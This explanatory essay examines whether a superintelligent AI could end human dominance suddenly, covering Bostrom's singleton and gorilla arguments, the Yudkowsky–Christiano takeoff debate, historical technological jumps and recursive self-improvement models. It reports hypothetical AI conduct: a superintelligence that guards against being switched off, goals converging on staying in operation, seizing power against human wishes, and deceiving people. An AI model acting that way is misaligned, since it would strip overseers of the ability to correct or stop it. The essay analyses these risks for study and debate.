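# What a superintelligent AI would do with control of the Earth, and whether human dominance could end suddenly

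## What would it mean for an AI to take over humanity's dominant position?

Superintelligence usually means an AI far more capable than any human or large human organisation at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. People who study the possibility disagree about whether anyone will build one, how fast it would pull ahead of humans, and what it would do afterwards. Most of them start from the idea that humans run the Earth because of their mental abilities, so something with better ones might come to run it instead. As early as 1951, Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls in *If We Succeed* (2022).

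The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Humans owe their position to some abilities that the brains of other animals lack. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way. Russell calls this "the gorilla problem". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes him as writing that about ten million years ago the gorillas' ancestors accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

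The gorilla comparison illustrates only dependence, which can go well or badly. People have cleared gorilla forests and have also set up gorilla reserves, and the gorillas had no say in either. The comparison is also a poor guide to how the change would come about, since gorillas did not design humans. Bostrom stresses that humans get the first move and can try to set the starting conditions. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines a superior alien civilisation sending word that it will land in thirty to fifty years. He adds that humans would have some say over AI that they would not have over the aliens. The alien example also shows that a change can be sudden without being a surprise, since the landing would change everything in a day but people would have decades of warning.

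### How capable is "superintelligent"?

Bostrom counts a mind as superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that people care about, a definition Fitch repeats in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom. This definition doesn't specify which humans, or how many of them at once. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could win any contest by building a superintelligence and giving it the task.

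The higher bar suits the question of dominance better. Governments, logging companies and conservation bodies decide what happens to gorillas, and a machine that could outthink any one scientist would still have to deal with all of them. But software may be able to progress from the abilities of one mind to those of an organisation more easily than people can, because operators can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, run the copies faster on better hardware, and pool what each copy learns. Genewein and colleagues therefore allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

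They draw no sharp line between human-level AI and superintelligence. They define both using a theoretical score, which is a system's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Scores form a continuum, with an ideal agent that no real computer could run at the top. Every system below that ideal has limits, so even one far more capable than human organisations would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

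In late 2026, AI's progress toward these standards is very uneven. AI systems have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They have also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, written in the proof-checking language Lean. In software, they have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. Genewein and colleagues call current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. None of these models outperforms a whole research field or a large company across the full range of its work.

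### Is there a ladder to climb?

All this assumes that "more capable" means something when comparing very different minds. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, disputed this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He thinks intelligence is a bundle of many modes of thought that differs between species, rather than the single scale people picture, with mice near the bottom and geniuses near the top. A squirrel, for example, remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns. Nobody has a measurement that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla. Machines already beat people on some dimensions and will beat them on many more, but Kelly expects that no one machine will win on all of them, because a machine designed to do everything will do some things worse than specialized ones. He concludes that "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

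In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell argues that a machine could in principle exceed humans on every dimension of intelligence that matters, but would not need to in order to take over humanity's dominant position. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive because humans let them. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody, applies stock objections to superhuman intelligence to machines bigger than people. A cargo ship is bigger than a person, even though height, weight and volume are different things and no formula ranks every pair of objects by "size".

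Russell seems right to reply that dominance requires superiority only in the abilities that confer power, which he defines as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Remembering where acorns are buried is not one of those abilities, but invention, planning, persuasion and running large organisations probably are, though it is hard to say how much of each would be enough. Kelly's own analogy with industrial machinery also weakens his case. He notes that no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task, but machines as a class do. Likewise, if a superintelligence can be a collective, it can include systems that specialise in different abilities.

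Part of the objection still holds, and Russell accepts its premise. He wrote in 2022 that AI abilities vary so much from one kind of task to another that there will be no single moment at which AI exceeds human intelligence. The premise is also some evidence against a sudden change. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), takes "intelligence" to be a name for having many good mental modules, with "no one place to improve it", so he cannot see how one project could race far ahead of the rest of the world. His argument concerns how fast AI improves and whether one project can outpace its rivals, so even if he is right, AI as a whole could still surpass humans.

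### Takeover, disempowerment and singletons

Surpassing humans in ability is different from taking their place. *Takeover* means that AI systems seize effectively all power against human wishes. *Disempowerment* means that humans permanently lose real influence over the future. Neither implies human extinction, and either can happen without the other. Gorillas lost their influence without anything that looks like a seizure of power, and humans might do the same by willingly handing decisions to machines, a few at a time, until they could no longer take them back. A takeover that humans later managed to undo would be takeover without disempowerment.

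An AI is *misaligned* if its goals seriously conflict with what its developers intended. In *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity*, Holden Karnofsky distinguishes this general problem from the narrower one of AI systems that defeat all of humanity. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users against its developers' intentions is misaligned, but it is not close to taking over.

A world that AI had taken over might contain many competing AI systems or just one. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton need not be an AI (a democratic world republic would qualify), nor need it be bad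 or even conspicuous. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise stays out of sight.

The standard story of a sudden takeover begins with *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones still. If this loop makes capability rise very rapidly, the result is an *intelligence explosion*, a phrase that I. J. Good introduced in 1965. How explosive the process gets depends partly on the *generation time*, the time each cycle takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) treats this as the neglected quantity in the whole subject. Some of the improvement would be in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company, a state or the AI itself got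 far enough ahead, it might hold a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world against all opposition, and might use it to form a singleton.

The next actions of an AI in that position would depend on its goals, and here the argument relies on two claims by Bostrom. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different goals give reasons for the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Many people accept some steps of this argument and reject others.

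### What exactly would be sudden?

In that story, three things change: what AI systems can do, how much of the world they control, and whether humans can still reverse course. People who argue about a "sudden" end to human dominance are often talking about different changes.

AI capability could jump without immediately changing who holds power. Suppose a company finishes a training run and finds that its new system is far more capable than anything before it. Outside the data centre, the same people still own the factories and command the armies. A shortage of intelligence is not all that holds progress back, and Kelly calls the belief that it is "thinkism". Cells metabolise at their own pace, for example, and nobody will discover how they age just by studying the existing literature more closely. Turning a lead in thinking into control of physical things could take weeks or decades.

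AI systems could gain power suddenly even if their capabilities improve slowly. Governments might tightly restrict slowly improving systems for years, then give them wide authority within a few months because a rival has done so. Or systems that already ran much of an economy might stop obeying, without any recent gain in ability.

Humans could gradually lose the ability to take back control, without any single event marking the loss. If hospitals, banks and power grids relied on AI a little more each year while fewer people remembered how to run them by hand, switching the systems off would at first cause a week of disruption. Thirty years later it would kill millions of people, and nobody would do it. Humans could also lose this ability suddenly. Turing spoke of "turning off the power at strategic moments" to keep machines subservient. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine would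 have foreseen this and taken precautions, because it cannot achieve its objective while it is off. If so, humans would lose the ability to switch it off once the precautions were complete, possibly well before they noticed any shift in who was in charge. Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever, given good enough surveillance and other security technology.

Whether a shift of power to AI could still be reversed is the question on which humans have the most to lose and the least evidence. Benchmarks roughly track capability, and economic statistics give some idea of who controls what, but nobody can measure reversibility. The pace of capability gains also matters here. Ord points out that larger jumps from one model release to the next would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that intermediate systems do. Genewein and colleagues suspect that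 the change will not come in one step and may be better described as a series of transformative changes across science and technology than as a single break when AI reaches human level.

### Sudden on which scale?

Even for capability alone, the same history can look gradual or explosive depending on the units. Ord illustrates this with chess programs, which researchers often rate in Elo points, as federations rate human players. The statistical model behind Elo assigns each player a strength, and the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of strength, with constants chosen to match an older rating system. Papers that describe progress in computer chess as linear are therefore right about Elo, but linear growth in Elo means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

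In a hypothetical example, a program gains a steady 40 Elo points a year against an opponent who never improves, and no games are drawn. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point gain multiplies the program's odds of winning by ten.

| Year | Elo gap | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 10 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 30 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
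| 40 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The Elo column rises in a straight line and the odds column rises exponentially. The last column barely changes for ten years, then the lead changes hands, and then it barely changes again. Control of the Earth is not a chess match, and there is no Elo rating for it. But if dominance depends on who would win a conflict, it behaves more like the last column than the other two, and a smooth rise in AI skill could end human dominance fairly quickly.

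The choice of scale also makes one old dispute less important. Kelly objected that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, and quoted the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had told him that exponential effort adds "levels" one at a time. If a level is roughly a fixed number of Elo points, then both men were describing a logarithmic scale, so steady progress on it is not evidence for or against an explosion.

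Some measures can even become infinite without anything dramatic happening. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails once in a hundred tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once in a thousand. Accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point, but the average run between failures has grown tenfold. At 100% that run becomes infinite, though the system has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord thinks the widely used "time horizon" of the evaluation group METR, which rates models by how long their tasks would take a human, is somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of computer work in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

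One way around the trouble is to count in years. A *discontinuity* is a jump well beyond what the earlier trend predicted, and researchers usually give its size in years of progress at the old rate. If the chess program reaches parity with its opponent and then gains 400 points overnight, it has jumped ten years. Using odds gives the same answer if one extends the old odds along their exponential curve. Extending them in a straight line, based on the last year's gain, makes the same jump about 44 years. Counting in years removes the units, but the result still depends on what one takes the old trend to be.

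## What do evolution and past technologies say about sudden jumps?

People who expect a sudden jump in AI most often point to human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees split about seven million years ago, which is recent compared with the roughly 500 million years that animals have been evolving. Their brains still have much the same structure, although a human's is three or four times bigger. Yet only humans came to dominate the planet. If a modest change in the brain gave humans that much more power, a modest change to an AI might do the same.

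In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander compares the growth of AI models to the growth of primate brains. The number of neurons roughly quadruples between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and roughly quadruples again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships, which nobody could have guessed from the first. AI developers also keep making their models several times bigger, and most of these increases might bring ordinary improvements before one brings a much larger change.

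Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, draws a lesson about minds in general from human evolution. Evolution shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains can design nuclear plants. Humans didn't have to evolve a separate instinct for metallurgy. He infers that some fairly small addition to an ape's brain must open up a huge range of new skills at once, and that AI developers could stumble on something similar.

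How sudden the human case was depends on the timescale. Seven million years is 1.4% of 500 million, and 1.4% of AI's seventy-year history is about one year, though Alexander calls this a very forced comparison. There were also intermediate stages. *Homo erectus* probably had language and spread across most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do. Farming began only about eleven thousand years ago, long after human brains had reached their present form. Much of the rise in human power therefore came from accumulated knowledge and population growth, without further change in the brain.

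### What evolution was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply in 2018. He argued that evolution selects for leaving descendants, and a chimpanzee slightly better at technology or science leaves hardly more descendants than its neighbours. So simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could have gone unused for millions of years. But AI developers select for usefulness. If a simple change would make their systems far more useful, they will probably make it early, while the systems are still weak, and progress will be smoother.

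Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that had cared about profit all along would never have had such a jump.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, tested Christiano's reply by asking whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will keep pursuing all the simple but powerful changes to their systems. The reply holds only if both answers are yes. Ngo gave the first a 50% chance and the second 30%, which makes 15% for both if they are independent. A reader objected that Ngo should therefore have moved a long way toward expecting a sudden jump. Ngo had moved only a little, because the analogy, Christiano's reply to it and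 his own argument about that reply could each be wrong.

Ngo used "simple" to mean a change that roughly 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture could achieve. Whether such changes existed depends on why chimpanzees have so little culture. Perhaps culture isn't very useful until copying becomes reliable. If each learner has a 90% chance of picking up a skill correctly, the skill lasts for a chain of about ten learners on average, and at 95% it lasts for about twenty. A slightly better memory could therefore double how long a group keeps what its members discover. Group size may matter in a similar way, since culture is probably more useful when there are more people to learn from. If this explanation is right, the jump comes from the nature of culture and would have happened even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along.

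But catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so each skill could cross its threshold at a different time while the total rose smoothly. Alternatively, culture may have been useful to chimpanzees all along, but evolution had trouble selecting for it. For example, the first speaker gains nothing from language without a listener, and listeners need some protection from liars. This explanation favours Christiano. Ngo gave it a 45% probability, compared with 40% for the threshold explanation and 15% for the idea that cultural skills are so complicated that they require many other abilities first.

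It is hard to say which side of such a threshold AI is on. Software copies without errors, so a model keeps its skills when it is copied from one machine to another. But the difference for humans was that each generation added to what the last one knew, and copying a finished model doesn't add any knowledge.

Ngo was more doubtful on his second question, whether developers will find the simple changes early. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers design only the outline of modern systems. Training fills in the rest, and nobody understands the result well. Developers may train a system on whatever tasks are easiest to score and hope that broader abilities follow, much as general intelligence in humans followed from making handaxes and gossiping. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime,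 so developers who find an insight ten years late can apply it with ten years' worth of extra computing power, which makes the jump bigger.

Critics of Ngo's test answer that developers don't have to be clever, because they only have to keep checking whether their systems are useful, which evolution never did. This argument is convincing for abilities that developers measure and sell, such as programming, but less convincing for abilities that few people test. Some of those, such as skill at deceiving people, could matter a great deal for control.

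The rise of humans shows that a small difference between minds can have enormous consequences. But it is weak evidence about how AI will come to have such consequences, because it happened only once and the process behind it differs from AI development in the respect under dispute.

### Jumps in past technologies

The research group AI Impacts (2015) began collecting possible sudden jumps in past technological progress to judge how likely one is in AI. Its researchers offered a bounty for suggestions, looked into the promising ones and gathered data for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books. At each point in a trend, they extended past progress along a straight line or an exponential curve, and measured any jump beyond it by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled.

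*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts ten events that produced a jump both large and robust. A jump counted as large if it exceeded a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and as robust if it also lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, which was a matter of judgement. Some of the ten events are below.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
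| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
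| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Before nuclear weapons, explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. On these round numbers, strength had been doubling every 500 years and then doubled eleven times at once, a jump equal to about 5,500 years of progress at the earlier rate. (AI Impacts used more detailed data and got 7,000 years.) If strength had instead been growing by a constant amount each year, the jump would equal about three million years of progress.

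Grace lists several possible explanations for the jump. Physicists had only just discovered fission, a source of energy far denser than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction needs a critical mass. The Manhattan Project spent far more on explosives than anyone had before, and by the time people understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to his view of technology, and says he would be fairly persuaded if the arguments for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong.

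A technology can make a sudden jump on one measure but not on another. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same blast. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took sixteen hours to carry 98 words. At that rate, a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Planes and missiles are a closer parallel to what people fear from AI, because both improved steadily before causing a jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Early planes were about as fast as ocean liners but could not cross an ocean. They got faster every year without affecting the record, and when their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record reflected all those years of progress at once. An intercontinental missile has to fly extremely fast just to get across, so the first one was bound to beat the planes' record by a wide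 margin. Grace points out that someone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted this. AI could make a similar jump if it must do something reliably before it can operate without people, because progress below that level would hardly show.

The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any before it. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which was closer to how warships had grown. A hyperbolic trend speeds up until it reaches infinity at a fixed date, and this one implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years.

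Several famous inventions barely departed from earlier trends. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths, partly because the earlier treatment already worked. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that many people credit with starting the modern AI boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend had a short history.

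Two patterns in the survey bear on the argument about evolution. First, trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, while other trends averaged 0.7. None of the six measures closest to a product's main purpose had a large jump. This is roughly what Christiano would predict, since people work hardest on the main purpose, although six is a small number. Second, the rate of progress changed sharply in fifteen trends, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature of superconduction had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. This pattern is less reassuring, because it suggests that a jump may be a sign of more fast progress to come.

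Even a trend with no jumps can catch people unprepared. Europeans developed large ships gradually, but the Aztecs experienced the arrival of those ships as a sudden change.

### How common are jumps?

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large and robust jump. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound on the chance that an arbitrary technology will have one, because it went looking for jumps and mostly studied cases where somebody already suspected one. The trends also cover long stretches of history, and the average trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump per year.

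One forecaster tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. Of these, 19 seemed to have had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. The forecaster called 12 of the jumps big and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard. That gives 4 out of 50, or roughly 10% after rounding up. For a technology that does jump, the chance of it happening in any given year is perhaps 1%.

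These numbers rest largely on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles. The guess of a third has some support, because AI Impacts had already studied eight of the same technologies and found jumps in three. The forecaster raised the estimate for AI to about 30%, but admitted to having no principled method for doing so. These estimates also assume that humans do the research, which is already less true of AI than of any technology on the list.

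A base rate of 10% makes a sudden jump unlikely, but likely enough to take seriously. That rate covers jumps of every kind, and most of those in the survey, such as the one made by the Paris Gun, did little to change who held power.

### A test that both sides could fail

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this at length in 2021. Christiano had given a checkable definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and doubling in four would require growth of 19% a year.

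Christiano argues that a cruder version of anything is easier to build, and that a cruder version of a very powerful AI would still be very useful. An AI that can transform the economy in four years should therefore come before one that can do it in a year. He also expects that, with hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars going into the field, somebody will already have made most of the easy improvements. He attributes the sudden progress of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, to a large laboratory entering a field where single programmers had done much of the earlier work.

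Yudkowsky expects no such four-year doubling. In his main scenario, the economy grows at about its usual pace until everyone dies. He says a technology always has precursors, but they may come only an hour before it and do very little. For example, nobody built a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also thinks regulation would keep moderately powerful AI from showing up in economic statistics. Getting permission to sell a vaccine takes years, even if designing it takes a day, and an AI capable of ending human control would not wait for permission.

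The historical record mostly favours Christiano. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies his definition to estimates of world output over the last twelve thousand years. Two doublings appear to have happened without an earlier one that took at most four times as long. Output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify. Estimates for such early dates are very rough, but if they are right, the economy has accelerated this abruptly before, though over thousands of years.

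"Slow" is a misleading word for the takeoff Christiano describes. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human work and that AI output triples every year. The table also assumes that human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year.

| Year | AI output compared with human output | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 101 | |
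| 1 | 4% | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 34% | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 100% | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 291% | 454 | 102% |

Output would more than double in the first four years and double again in the fifth, so Christiano would win. But the economy would look only slightly unusual after one year, and humans would produce about a quarter of world output after five. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as humans. The economy would have grown by only about a quarter in the four years before that, so Yudkowsky would win, at least technically.

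In early 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that the four-year doubling would come first at 69%, about four points lower than before the debate. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. The test can settle the matter only very late, because both men expect much the same world until growth takes off. Humans could lose the ability to take back control while output is still growing normally.

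They did bet on one nearer-term question, whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, as Christiano (2022) recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Yudkowsky won. Christiano had said that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also warned that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) also cautions against reading much into the result, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved.

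### AI progress through 2026

World output is still growing by a few per cent a year, so neither side has won the main argument. AI progress has sped up since the two sides debated this, but so far this looks more like a change of rate than a jump.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time those models arrived. The fourth measure allowed only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setting that recent training had not focused on.

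The nearest thing to a recent jump is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, named for the model's apparent advance, asks whether a faster trend was beginning. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic released later, was within the margin of error of the old trend.

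Five months is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even its smallest category of jump. But ten years may be the wrong standard for a field that moves this fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so a ten-year jump would mean more than thirty doublings at once. A one-year jump would be too small to count, even though it would multiply the time horizons by about ten.

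People also dispute whether the measures that improve smoothly are the ones that matter. Language models have long improved steadily at predicting text, and Astral Codex Ten reproduces a graph on which the early GPT models mostly continue the existing trend. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that no one could tell from those scores when a model would stop being a toy and become useful. Christiano replied that he was willing to predict gradual change in revenue, jobs or any other measure critics named. Part of Gwern's objection has since grown stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published how well their models predict text over time, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

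Christiano named another milestone that should come well before any doubling of world output: AI that doubles the productivity of the whole process of improving AI, even after accounting for bottlenecks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. Outsiders cannot easily check how much AI is speeding up progress. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

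## Could AI that improves AI leap far past humans in a short time?

The mathematician I. J. Good first argued that AI could quickly surpass humans by improving itself. In the 1965 passage that Ord quotes, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design an even better one, until "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

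Machines that can build better machines won't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, though Good thought they "unquestionably" would. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10% better than itself, that successor builds one 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. The machines never stop improving, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that Good's explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find, or if the loop needs something that AI can't supply. So it matters how the gains change from one generation to the next, and how long each generation takes.

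### The standard model

Most recent work adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. For AI, let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research a given computer can do when running it, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth of A is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as the technology improves. This fits what has happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research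 effort.

The result changes once AI does the research. The amount of labour is then the stock of computing power, C, times the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Percentage growth is now proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises if λ exceeds β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if β is larger. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. For example, if λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 100 days, the tenth takes 54 days. If the two values are swapped, the tenth takes 187 days. A small difference between λ and β can therefore determine whether growth explodes or slows down, and nobody has measured either value well.

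Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, while other researchers use it for the ratio λ/β. Both pass 1 at the same point, but in the example the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2. The ratio is more useful for forecasting because researchers can estimate it from historical data. When software improves at a steady percentage rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles twice in the time that research effort doubles once, the ratio is 2.

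Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. The computing power needed to train a language model of a given ability had been halving about every eight months, and the cost of running one about every four. Forethought used a halving time of six months for both and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster, which would put r above 1. But it measured effort by the number of human researchers. Developers were also giving those researchers far more computing power for experiments, and counting that as effort would lower r.

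Ord emphasises another limitation of the model. A larger A means more research from the same computers, as if the developer had hired more staff of the same ability, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". Because an AI could also work on making its successors cleverer, he treats the model as something like a lower bound.

### Why the length of a generation matters

If r stays above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date in the equation. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. Other researchers usually mean that the equation might fit well for a while before something else determines how A grows.

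In August 2026 Ord showed that even the mathematical infinity is harder to reach than the equation implies. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. If each of these cycles takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can finish before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite however large the gains become.

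A reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to infinity. Even very short generations, for example, can't take A to infinity if its gains add up to a finite total.

Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, successive generations take times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. Those times add up to infinity, so A never reaches infinity. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. These times have a finite total but the gains add up to infinity, so A reaches infinity in a finite time.

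But this distinction is a poor guide to danger. If time is measured in years and A starts at 1, A in the first case has more than 600 digits after just over two years. In the second case, A takes about a century to reach infinity and grows very little for most of that time, so people living through the first would have much more to worry about.

An example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff is closer to real life. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and run on those computers themselves. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and the next a quarter. If this pattern continued forever, the times would add up to four years. Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips.

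| Time | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Year 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| Year 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| Year 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
| Year 4 | Infinite | 32 times |
| Year 5 | | 512 times |
| Year 6 | | 8,192 times |

With the three-month minimum, growth settles at 16-fold a year, which is still explosive by ordinary standards. With a one-year minimum, speed would only double each year. For human control, how short a generation can get therefore matters more than whether it can shrink to nothing.

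In practice, generation times (how long each round of improvement takes) vary enormously. An AI can take seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and plan its work. Improving a model's main training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the quick rounds of improvement to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. Ord also suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times.

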